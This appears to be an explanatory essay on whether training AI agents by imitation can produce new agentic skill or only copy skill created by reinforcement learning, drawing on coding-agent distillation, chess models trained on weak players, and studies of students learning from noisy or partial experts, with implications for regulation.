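# Whether imitation can create new agentic skill or only copy skill made by reinforcement learning

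## What the claim says and why it matters

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It becomes an agent when developers connect its output to something that can act. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. Agentic skill is the ability to pursue a goal through many such rounds, choosing actions and reacting to their results. Repairing a program and answering a question that needs several searches both take this skill.

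Models acquire agentic skill in two main ways. In imitation, a developer collects records of a person or another model at work and trains the new model to predict what they did. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes well-scored behaviour more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI that has no goals of its own, treats these as the two main methods for training the most advanced systems.

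Some people hold that only reinforcement learning can produce new agentic skill, and that imitation just copies skill from one model to another. If they are right, a rule could ban reinforcement learning on agentic tasks but allow imitation, and existing skill would spread without the best systems improving. This belief combines several claims that can be true or false separately. Following one task through both kinds of training shows why the belief is plausible.

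### Copying a repair

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A program fails its tests because a new release of a software library removed a function it relied on. A coding agent runs the tests, traces the failure to the missing function, and swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere in the code. A narrow test passes, but the full set of tests shows that the change has broken something else. The agent undoes the change, writes a small wrapper that supports the new release and leaves the rest of the program alone, and reruns the full set of tests, which now passes.

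A trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent saw, did and got back. The agent that produced it is the teacher, and a model that learns from it is the student. The student usually learns by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the parameters of a model that already handles language so that it gives a higher probability to what the teacher wrote. When the teacher is also a model, this is called distillation.

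Each step of the repair becomes a small prediction exercise. The student reads everything the teacher had seen up to that moment and has to predict the teacher's next action. After the full set of tests fails, for instance, the right prediction is "undo the change". Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write the objective for trajectories of this kind. In slightly simplified notation, training minimises

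$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \text{teacher}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory from the teacher, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, $a_t$ is what the teacher then did (including any reasoning it wrote down first), and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives to that action. The history includes test results, but the student isn't trained to predict them because they come from the computer, not the agent. $L$ is a cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's predictions fit the teacher's choices. The penalty for a step is about 0.1 if the student gave the teacher's action a 90% chance, and about 2.3 if it gave that action a 10% chance. The expected penalty is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly.

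The formula has no term for whether the program works at the end. The student is trained to copy the sweeping change that broke the program just as much as the wrapper that fixed it, and a student that minimised $L$ perfectly would make the same mistake as often as its teacher does. *SWE-Lego* (2026), a project that trains program-fixing agents by supervised fine-tuning alone, points out that naive copying can reinforce a teacher's intermediate errors. A developer can give some steps less weight or keep only the trajectories that end in success, but the information about success then comes from how someone has chosen or weighted the data, which is outside the objective. The right choice isn't obvious either. Luo and colleagues note that a corpus of clean successes can lose examples of noticing a mistake and recovering from it, which is what makes the repair above instructive.

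### Rewarding a repair

Now give the same broken program to a model with no teacher. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem up almost exactly this way. The model issues commands, reads their output and ends the episode by submitting a patch. The reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, and no intermediate step earns anything. Leaving aside a penalty for attempts that run too long, training maximises

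$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(\tau)\right]$$

Two things have changed. The trajectories come from the model in training, and success is now the whole of the objective.

The model makes ten attempts at each problem, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose two of the ten pass. The average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each success gets a score of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2 and each failure gets −0.5. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those scores. It would reinforce an attempt that went straight to the wrapper, even if no teacher had ever demonstrated that approach, and discourage one that made the sweeping change and submitted it after one narrow test.

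Reinforcement learning requires some attempts to succeed. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. This is the main reason developers usually train by imitation first and use reinforcement learning afterwards. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose queries were at first so malformed that every attempt failed in the same way. The agent could learn from the reward only after a short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples made its attempts differ in quality.

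Golubev and colleagues started with an open 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs. Fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts raised its score to 20%, largely by teaching it to format commands properly, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. They also collected published scores for similar agents. Three agents trained without a stronger teacher, including theirs, scored between 21.6% and 42.2%, while six that learned from a stronger model scored between 20.6% and 40.2%. The agents started from different models and used different data, so the comparison is not controlled, but it gives no sign that copying produces lesser skill. *SWE-Lego* later reached 52.6% on the same test with a 32-billion-parameter student model whose agentic training used no reinforcement learning.

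Imitation and reinforcement learning can also differ greatly in scale. *SWE-Next* (2026) used eight graphics processors to fine-tune a student model on 3,700 trajectories, selected from those that the commercial models Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini produced while solving programming tasks. The developers of the coding model Qwen3-Coder ran reinforcement learning across 20,000 simulated environments at once, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

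### Why a limit seems natural

Verma concludes, as the imitation objective suggests, that a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best become as good as the demonstrator. His search agent had been trained on hundreds of examples of people who found their first results thin and searched again. Given a real question, it ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. In his view, it had learned what searching looks like but not when a second search is worthwhile, and more examples would not have helped because no collection of them covers every situation that calls for that judgement.

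*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the intuition for an idealised case, in which a student has unlimited data from several experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. A student that minimises cross-entropy reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities. Expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so the student's reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's. If one expert repairs 30% of failing programs and another 50%, a perfect imitator of both repairs 40%.

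The proof requires that the student act in proportion to the probabilities it has learned and that every expert be equally likely to answer every question. Zhang and colleagues say that a student might outperform the experts if the second condition were dropped. In practice, students also have finite data and prior training, and they generalise to cases nobody demonstrated. These differences can help or hurt a student, which may fall short of its teacher because an early mistake puts it in a situation the teacher never faced.

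Some specialists state the limit more strongly than others. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robots that learn to handle objects, says that demonstrations set an upper bound on the robot's performance. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) says only that the learner is "not in general intended to outperform the expert", which describes the method's purpose and leaves open whether a learner could do so.

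### Three claims that come apart

The *teacher limit*, just described, is the claim that a student cannot outperform the best teacher in its training data. The *frontier limit* is the claim that imitation cannot produce a system more capable than the best one that already exists. The *origin claim* is the historical claim that any agentic skill passed on by imitation was first created by reinforcement learning.

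In one chess experiment, a model exceeded the teacher limit but not the frontier limit. Zhang and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in games between people rated no higher than 1000. When it nearly always played the move it assigned the highest probability, it performed at a rating of around 1500, far above anyone it had learned from. It was still much weaker than the best chess player available, since the chess program Stockfish was rated 1842 and 2142 at two of the settings the researchers used as opponents.

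Most statements of the frontier limit rest on observation of the industry, not on a theorem. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might compete. They can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI judges that only invention offers a chance of overtaking the leaders, while the other two mainly help a company catch up. It adds that catching up makes overtaking easier later, so the line between copying and advancing is not perfectly sharp.

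If all the teachers are AI systems, the teacher limit implies the frontier limit, because the best teacher cannot be better than the best existing system. The frontier limit does not imply the teacher limit, so a student surpassing weak teachers is little evidence about the frontier. When the teachers are people, the teacher limit no longer implies the frontier limit. On tasks where people still outperform every AI system, a student that only matched them would be the best system yet, which would violate the frontier limit but not the teacher limit.

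People are the obvious problem for the origin claim too, since no laboratory trained the chess players whose games Zhang and colleagues used. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues more generally that people are agents with goals, so a model that learns to continue human writing is learning to imitate agents. A defender could answer that people also learn by trial and error, and that evolution and experience did the reinforcing. That may be true, but the claim would then lose most of its practical use, because no regulator could have prevented that reinforcement.

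Machine teachers don't always fit the claim neatly either. Kang and colleagues used a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model as the teacher and prompted it to work in steps. Prompted this way, it averaged 46.0 across eight sets of factual and mathematical questions, against 39.5 when it only reasoned in text, and training on its trajectories improved students of between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The teacher's earlier training may have included other kinds of reinforcement learning, so this case is evidence only against the narrower claim that a teacher must have had reinforcement learning on agentic tasks.

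The word "created" is also open to doubt. Verma found that reinforcement learning at his small scale mostly made his model more reliable at things it could already do. Accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points, while coverage, the share of tasks the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, fell by about three. In the first stage of Golubev and colleagues' reinforcement learning, by contrast, the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 43.0% to 54.6%. Ten attempts are too few to show what a model could never have done before, but the gain is hard to explain by reliability alone. Whether reinforcement learning makes new skill or brings out skill already latent in human text probably depends on the task and the scale, and the origin claim requires that it make new skill.

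The origin claim can also be true when both limits are false. For example, reinforcement learning might produce several models, each the best at a different kind of repair. A student that combined their strengths would be better overall than any earlier model, though all its skill would still come from reinforcement learning.

### What a rule would have to rely on

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation. A narrower rule would allow AI only as a tool and have inspectors check training runs for agentic reinforcement learning. Inspectors could miss an agent that learned the same skill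 by imitation, because a developer can train it with a few thousand trajectories and a handful of processors, in what looks like ordinary training on text, with no simulated environments or rewards to find. If the frontier limit holds, imitation lets more developers reach the existing level of skill but does not raise that level, so the rule might still delay further advances. If the limit fails, imitation alone could make the best systems more capable. If the origin claim is true, inspectors could concentrate on the developers whose reinforcement learning produces skill for others to copy. But if recordings of people at work are enough, a developer could build a capable agent without any of those developers being involved.

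## Chess models trained on weaker players

Chess is a good test of the teacher limit because a game takes dozens of connected decisions and rating systems put people and programs on one scale. On scales such as Elo and Glicko-2, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%. The chess website Lichess publishes its users' games with their ratings, so researchers can train a student only on weak players' games and measure whether it becomes stronger than those players.

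Zhang and colleagues, who ran the chess experiment mentioned earlier, use the word "transcendence" for a student whose average reward is higher than that of every expert in its training data:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the experts, $\hat f$ is the student, and $R$ is the average reward over a set of test positions. Beating the average expert, or most of the experts, does not count.

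### How a vote can beat every voter

Their Proposition 1 is the averaging argument from the previous section, in which a perfect imitator earns the average of its experts' rewards:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

This holds for a student that plays moves in proportion to the probabilities it has learned, but its moves can be chosen differently. A setting called temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. In the form most language models use, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a student gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, it plays them in those proportions at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the proportions become 81%, 14% and 5%, and close to zero it plays the first move every time. Lowering the temperature doesn't change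 the model's parameters or add any information about chess.

The student's probabilities represent how often its teachers would play each move. Sampling at a very low temperature turns these probabilities into a vote, in which the move the teachers would play most often always wins. The table shows an example with three players in the same position.

| What each player does | What the student learns | Right when it copies in proportion | Right when it plays the likeliest move |
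|---|---|---|---|
| Right move 60%, a different favourite mistake 40% | Right move 60%, three mistakes 13% each | 60% | 100% |
| Right move 40%, a different favourite mistake 60% | Right move 40%, three mistakes 20% each | 40% | 100% |
| Right move 40%, the same mistake 60% | Right move 40%, one mistake 60% | 40% | 0% |

In the second row, every player chooses a wrong move more than half the time, and each player's favourite move is wrong. The student still finds the right move, because the mistakes are split among three moves and the right one gets the most votes overall. When the players share a mistake, voting makes the student worse than the players, who find the right move 40% of the time while the student never does.

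Zhang and colleagues prove (Proposition 2) that a student beats its best teacher at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it does so when it always plays its most likely move. A low temperature is therefore enough only if the vote is good. Their other two propositions describe cases in which it is.

Proposition 3 needs only one teacher, who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random legal move. Suppose there are 30 legal moves, one of them best, and the teacher plays at random 90% of the time. The teacher then plays the best move 13% of the time and each of the others 3%. A student that learns from this teacher and always plays the most likely move plays perfectly, even though the teacher errs 87% of the time. Proposition 4 replaces this teacher with specialists, each perfect in one kind of position and random in all the others. Ten such specialists together produce the same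 13% and 3%, and the student combines their strengths as long as the test includes at least two kinds of position. Both proofs assume that errors are spread evenly over all the moves, which is a generous assumption about real players.

### Three models and three ceilings

The researchers took about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023 and made three training sets by discarding games with players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. They trained a separate 50-million-parameter transformer on each set, which took 6 to 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and named the models ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training text gave the moves and result of each game in standard chess notation, with no rules, ratings or picture of the board.

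The vote is less direct here than in the proofs for two reasons. First, the models write a move one character at a time, so the vote is over characters. If a queen move has 30% support and two knight moves have 25% each, the model begins with "N" even though the queen move is the most popular. Second, almost every position after about move 15 is new, so no group of teachers has voted on it. The student has to predict the teachers' moves from similar positions. The method still succeeds, which is evidence that the student generalises, and the idealised theory does not include generalisation.

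Each model played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish. The researchers had first rated those levels in games on Lichess so that they could put the results on the site's rating scale. The weakest level was rated 1552. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Both were trained without rewards, yet they surpassed the players they had learned from, ChessFormer 1000 by nearly 500 points. This happened only at low temperatures, as Proposition 1 predicts. ChessFormer 1500 played at about the level of its teachers.

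These ratings are uncertain because they all come from games against one engine. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measured the possible error by playing about 65,000 games among 20 chess programs. One network was rated 1890 against Stockfish and another program 2001, but the network took 57.5% of the points when the two played each other. Among programs of roughly this strength, counting results against all opponents changed ratings by up to about 160 points. An error of that size would still leave ChessFormer 1000 far above its teachers. ChessFormer 1300's success is less certain because its margin was about 200 points.

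Badanin also retested ChessFormer 1500, which rated 1733 against Stockfish and 1642 across all opponents. These ratings do not show that the model passed its ceiling, because Badanin's scale is not the Lichess scale and the models could choose only among legal moves in these games, which removed one of the ways they had lost in the original test.

### Where the gain comes from

To measure the effect of low temperature, Zhang and colleagues had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each turn, they also sampled 100 moves the model might have played at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%.

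Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions but helped a lot in a small share of them, sometimes by more than five points. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonably for a while and then blundering. If different players blunder at different moments, the vote leaves out most of the blunders. The model was still a poor player by an engine's standards. It chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at a temperature of 1.

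Lower temperatures also improved several existing language models' answers on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. This is some evidence that the effect extends beyond chess, but the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from, so it is not direct evidence about the teacher limit.

### Why the third model stopped at its ceiling

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The 1500-rated players make fewer random errors than the 1000-rated players, so a vote has fewer errors to remove.

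They tested this by measuring the entropy, or variety, of players' moves in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Entropy is zero if everybody plays the same move and highest if players choose all the legal moves equally often. Average entropy fell as the rating limit rose, as their explanation requires. The explanation is plausible but not established. Positions that common occur mostly in the opening and the endgame, whereas many decisive mistakes happen in the middle of the game, where there is almost no data. The researchers also had just three models to compare, and they did not train any two on equally strong groups of players whose moves differed in variety.

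Badanin's results are evidence against the alternative explanation that a model this small, working from text alone, cannot play much better than 1500. Another model of the same size, which also writes games character by character but was trained on different records, rated about 140 points higher than ChessFormer 1500 on both of Badanin's scales.

The Maia engines, an older family of models that also learn to predict human moves, take the board as input. Maia Chess' *maia v1* describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from players in a narrow rating band, from 1100 to 1199 for the lowest version to 1900 to 1999 for the highest. In a blog post, Zhang and colleagues say the lowest version inspired their work because it consistently played at about 1500. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, all nine versions play above the level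 of their training games. If that is right, voting can help even with players well above 1500, and ChessFormer 1500's ceiling probably had as much to do with the model as with the players it learned from.

### Mistakes that a vote keeps

The Maia announcement compares playing the lowest version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players". The committee averages out its members' individual mistakes but still makes many human-like blunders, which are the mistakes its members have in common, as in the last row of the table.

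There is direct evidence that weak players share mistakes. Maia's developers report on Lichess' *Maia public website* that the version trained on 1100-rated players predicts more than half of such players' moves, and that it predicts them much better than the moves of 1900-rated players. If weak players mixed good moves with random blunders, a model would have no distinctive 1100-rated style to learn. Shared mistakes may be why voting raised ChessFormer 1000 to about 1500 and no further.

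Chess may even be a favourable case. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe that non-experts in a subject often share misconceptions about it, so their errors may not cancel out. They also study other ways a student can exceed its sources, which the next section covers.

Badanin also demonstrated this unintentionally in another part of the project. Badanin wanted written descriptions of the playing style in 30 million cases and used a 31-billion-parameter language model to write the first three million sets. About 4.5% of its descriptions contradicted the game, such as by mentioning a sacrifice that never happened. Badanin then trained a one-billion-parameter model on these descriptions and had it always choose its most likely output, which removes random errors. The student contradicted the game as often as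 its teacher. Its error rate fell to 0.5% only after Badanin used an automatic check to remove every set that contained a contradiction and trained the student again. The teacher's errors must have been largely systematic, and removing them required information from outside the teacher.

### Students of a much stronger player

Voting makes up for teachers' scattered errors, so it should help least when the teacher makes few of them. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) provides a test. The researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates and had the networks play the move with the highest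 predicted chance of winning. Unlike Stockfish, the networks don't search through possible continuations before moving.

In a tournament between programs, the largest network rated 2299 and the version of Stockfish that had taught it rated 2711. The 412-point gap implies that the network would score about 9% of the points in a match between them. The network's famous Lichess rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, comes only from games against people, so it can't be compared directly with Stockfish's 2711. Making the network larger helped less and less. Going from 9 million to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and then doubling the size added 40.

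Low temperature cannot close this gap, because the network already plays its top choice. The gap comes mostly from the network's own error, since it has to approximate in one quick calculation per move what Stockfish finds by searching. Ruoss and colleagues consider this a safety advantage. They argue that a network trained this way is "unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle", meaning its teacher, and so is unlikely to bring sudden unknown capabilities. A rule that left imitation unrestricted would rest on similar reasoning, and their results support that reasoning for a single strong teacher.

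However, their account of where Stockfish's skill comes from poses a problem for the origin claim. Stockfish 16 combines search with a network trained on the evaluations of an earlier version, whose rules for judging a position were written by people. On this account, no reinforcement learning was used to produce a teacher that plays a long game well.

In later work, students have come closer to their teachers' strength but have not matched it. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict the next move and the moves after it. This made it 653 points stronger than a network that copied only the next move, but it remained more than 500 points below its Stockfish teacher. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a small student that could also search rated 2873, compared with 3251 for its teacher, when both examined 100,000 possibilities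 per move. Badanin trained a network further on 17,561 games by Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Its rating rose from 1890 to 1903, which is within the margin of error. Badanin attributes this result to a lack of data, since even a prolific player doesn't play enough games for a network to learn from.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives one reason why such students fall short. A player that searches reaches different positions from one that does not, so a student without search soon faces positions that are rare in its training data. The paper proposes reinforcement learning through self-play, which would train the student on the positions it actually reaches.

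The strongest of these students comes from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different design from the ChessFormer models despite the name. It is a network of 191 million parameters trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learns by playing itself, using games from one of Leela's reinforcement learning runs. Without search, the student rated 2466, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest network on the same scale. Leela was more than 100 points stronger with the student in its search than with an older network it had used in tournaments. Versions of Leela with networks of the Chessformer design later beat Stockfish in several major competitions.

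This result comes closer to breaking the frontier limit than any from the weak-player experiments, because imitation alone trained a network that improved one of the best chess engines in the world. But a better design and search during play contributed a great deal to the improvement, and the researchers compared the new engine with one that used an older network, not with the teacher. Leela's ordinary training already alternates between searching for better moves and imitating what the search found, similar to the repeated rounds of imitation used with terminal agents.

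A student can also appear to beat its teacher when it has had two teachers. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Gemini 3 Flash chess puzzles with Stockfish's solutions, and asked it to explain each solution as if it were discovering it. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the explanations. After this imitation stage, the student solved 40.9% of a set of test puzzles, about the same as the 40.8% Gemini solved without the solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised the student's score to 48.1%. Its skill at puzzles did not carry over to full games. When Badanin had it play 1,000 of them against a weakened Stockfish, it drew 12 and won none.

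### What a vote cannot add

Sampling at a low temperature acts like a vote among the players the model was trained on, so it can only choose moves that some of them might play. If none of them would ever consider a certain sacrifice, and the model reproduces their habits exactly, the sacrifice has zero probability at any temperature.

Removing errors can still matter a lot in a long task. The games that Zhang and colleagues analysed lasted 38 moves on average. Someone who makes the right choice 95% of the time will get through 40 choices without a mistake only 13% of the time. If the teachers' mistakes are scattered, a student that always makes their most popular choice will get through every time. The student would then be more reliable than any of its teachers, even though it only makes choices that they usually make themselves.

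Zhang and colleagues write that their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond the reach of a human expert. They also say they have not shown any new abstract reasoning, "just denoising of errors".

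## Students of noisy or partial experts

Nobody could control how the chess players differed, so the reasons some students surpassed them remain partly guesswork. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by building artificial experts and choosing what each one knew. They tested three ways a student can outperform all its experts: the experts' errors can cancel out, the student can rely on whichever expert knows the subject, or the student can combine facts that are spread across different experts.

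### A world of invented facts

The researchers took a network of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini replace the names with invented ones. The resulting knowledge graph has about 25,000 people, places and other things, joined by 54,500 links that each record one fact. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, whose head of government is Morrathis Voidstrider. Because these facts had never appeared anywhere else, a student could learn them only from the experts.

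Each expert has its own version of the graph. Where an expert is wrong, its version replaces the correct name with another of the same kind, such as one country with another. A program turns each expert's version into millions of short paragraphs, and a pretrained language model learns by imitation to predict them. In the test, the model completes sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is", and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true graph. In all but the hardest experiments, the student model is GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

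These experiments test recall. The experts and students never choose an action and react to its result, so any conclusion about agentic skill is an extrapolation.

### Errors that cancel

In the first set of experiments, all the experts wrote about everything and made errors independently. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the student answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

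This is the voting effect from the chess experiments under ideal conditions, because the 80 or so experts who are wrong about a typical fact give many different wrong names.

Developers used this effect long before large language models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained one network to reproduce the averaged predictions of several, which are usually better than any single network's. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, found that a student could beat a single teacher of identical design. On a test with 100 image categories, students of one design made errors 16.7% of the time, against 17.7% for their teacher. Part of the gain survived when the researchers scrambled the teacher's probabilities for the wrong categories, so copying what the teacher had learned does not explain all of it. The gains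 levelled off after a few generations of students. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later found that averaging successive generations worked less well than averaging networks trained separately, as one would expect if much of the benefit comes from independent errors.

### Experts who know different things

Voting fails when most people share a misconception, but a student can still learn the right answer if the few who know the subject write most of the text about it. Abreu and colleagues allow for this by dropping the averaging proof's assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question.

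Take two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $g(a \mid x)$ be the probability that an answer to question $x$ in the training data came from expert $a$, and let $r_x(f_a)$ be that expert's average reward on the question. A student that copies the data perfectly, and samples in proportion to what it has learned, earns

$$g(a \mid x)\, r_x(f_a) + g(b \mid x)\, r_x(f_b)$$

Theorem 2.1 gives a condition that must hold if this student is to beat both experts:

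$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

The formula means that the expert who writes more about a question must tend to be better at it. It follows from adding the student's leads over the two experts, which must both be positive. The student's lead over $a$ is the average of $g(b \mid x)(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))$, and its lead over $b$ is the average of $g(a \mid x)(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))$.

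Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 10% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, a student that imitates their combined text scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, even without a low temperature. If they wrote equal amounts on both subjects, the student scores 50%, the same as each expert.

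The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were right 90% of the time on both subjects, the cryptographer were right 10% of the time, and the lawyer wrote 80% of all the text, the formula would be positive, but the student would still score only 74%, below the lawyer's 90%.

To test this route, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 areas and made each expert more accurate in some than in others. A setting called $\alpha$ controlled how strictly experts kept to what they knew. An expert with accuracy $s$ in an area wrote down each fact there with probability

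$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

An expert who knows 1% of an area writes about only 1% of its facts at $\alpha = 1$, but about 21% of them at $\alpha = 0.8$, getting nearly all of those wrong. The student's accuracy rose with $\alpha$, and with enough experts it came close to 100% even when each expert knew only 1% of the whole graph. The experts' errors cancelling out may have contributed, because the researchers describe generating each expert's errors separately and did not give the experts shared misconceptions.

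People sometimes go beyond the subjects they know, but a developer may be able to work out whom to trust. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune language models on many people's labels while estimating each person's expertise, using only a record of who supplied which label. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does something similar for demonstrations by people whose skill varies and is unknown, although it also includes a stage of online learning beyond the fixed demonstrations.

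### Facts that no single expert holds

Relying on the right expert works only if some expert knows the answer. To test whether a student could go further, Abreu and colleagues gave each expert perfect knowledge of one area and asked questions that required knowledge of more than one. For example, one expert might know where Glimmerhold died and another who governs Galadron Abyss, but neither could say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died.

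The student, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained on six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step answers. Each two-step answer drew on only one expert's knowledge, so the student learned the form of a two-step question without seeing any answer that combined knowledge from different experts.

| Condition | Accuracy on questions that cross between experts |
|---|---|
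| Guessing the commonest answer of the right kind | 20% |
| All 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate name before answering | Over 60% |

The student recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so its failures were in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-step examples, but the experts' knowledge limits how many such examples exist. Rewording the two-step examples made no difference.

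The researchers offer an explanation of why combination happens at all. A student can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. If $|D|$ is the number of two-step examples, $|F^{(1)}|$ the number of single facts and $\kappa_{\text{comp}}$ a fixed cost of learning to do two lookups, the second solution is at least as compact when

$$|D| \ge |F^{(1)}| + \kappa_{\text{comp}}$$

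A student biased toward compact solutions will then answer questions that combine facts from different experts, because the same two lookups work for any pair of facts. However, the student in the experiment still got about two thirds of the questions wrong, even with 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 facts. Either two lookups are hard to learn or real training only weakly favors compact solutions.

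Later work confirms that models have trouble combining facts without writing anything down. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-step questions if the intermediate name had not appeared in any two-step training example. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing on a simple two-step question about birth years.

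Much larger models do better. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three leading open models combined two remembered facts 37–64% of the time without writing out their reasoning, although they knew every fact. When the facts were in the prompt, the models succeeded at least 94% of the time, even with three steps. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the difficulty to how fine-tuning stores facts. After the researchers changed the form of storage, models combined newly learned facts more often than facts they already knew, so the weakness is probably not a permanent limit of imitation.

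Agents usually work under the easier conditions. A coding agent that finds the name of a missing function has that name in its input when it chooses the next command. Abreu and colleagues point out that once a student writes down the intermediate name, it only has to rely on the right expert for each step. Their result of over 60% is therefore probably a better guide to agents than the 34%, though it still measures recall.

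### Teachers who err in the middle of a task

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies what a student can learn from an expert that sometimes takes wrong actions in tasks with many steps. One wrong action in such a task can spoil everything that follows, whereas getting one fact wrong need not stop an expert from getting the next one right.

They imagine a clean expert, $\pi^\star$, whom the student never sees. The student sees a noisy expert, which acts as the clean one would with probability $1 - \eta$ and otherwise picks an action from a noise distribution $\nu$:

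$$\pi^\star_\eta(a \mid s) = (1 - \eta)\,\pi^\star(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the situation and $a$ is the action. To compete with the clean expert, the student must earn nearly as much reward as that expert would have earned without the noise. When the noise substantially lowers the expert's reward, a student that succeeds outperforms the noisy expert it learned from, but the clean expert's reward is still the upper limit.

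Without noise, a student can learn well from fixed records of the teacher's work. Foster, Block and Misra showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the number of records needed in this case does not have to grow with the task's length, as long as the total reward stays within a fixed range. Sriraman and colleagues prove that with noise, the number of records must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-H}$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of steps with noise and $H$ is the number of steps. With noise at 5% of steps, this factor is about 8 for a task of 40 steps, 170 for 100 steps and 28,500 for 200.

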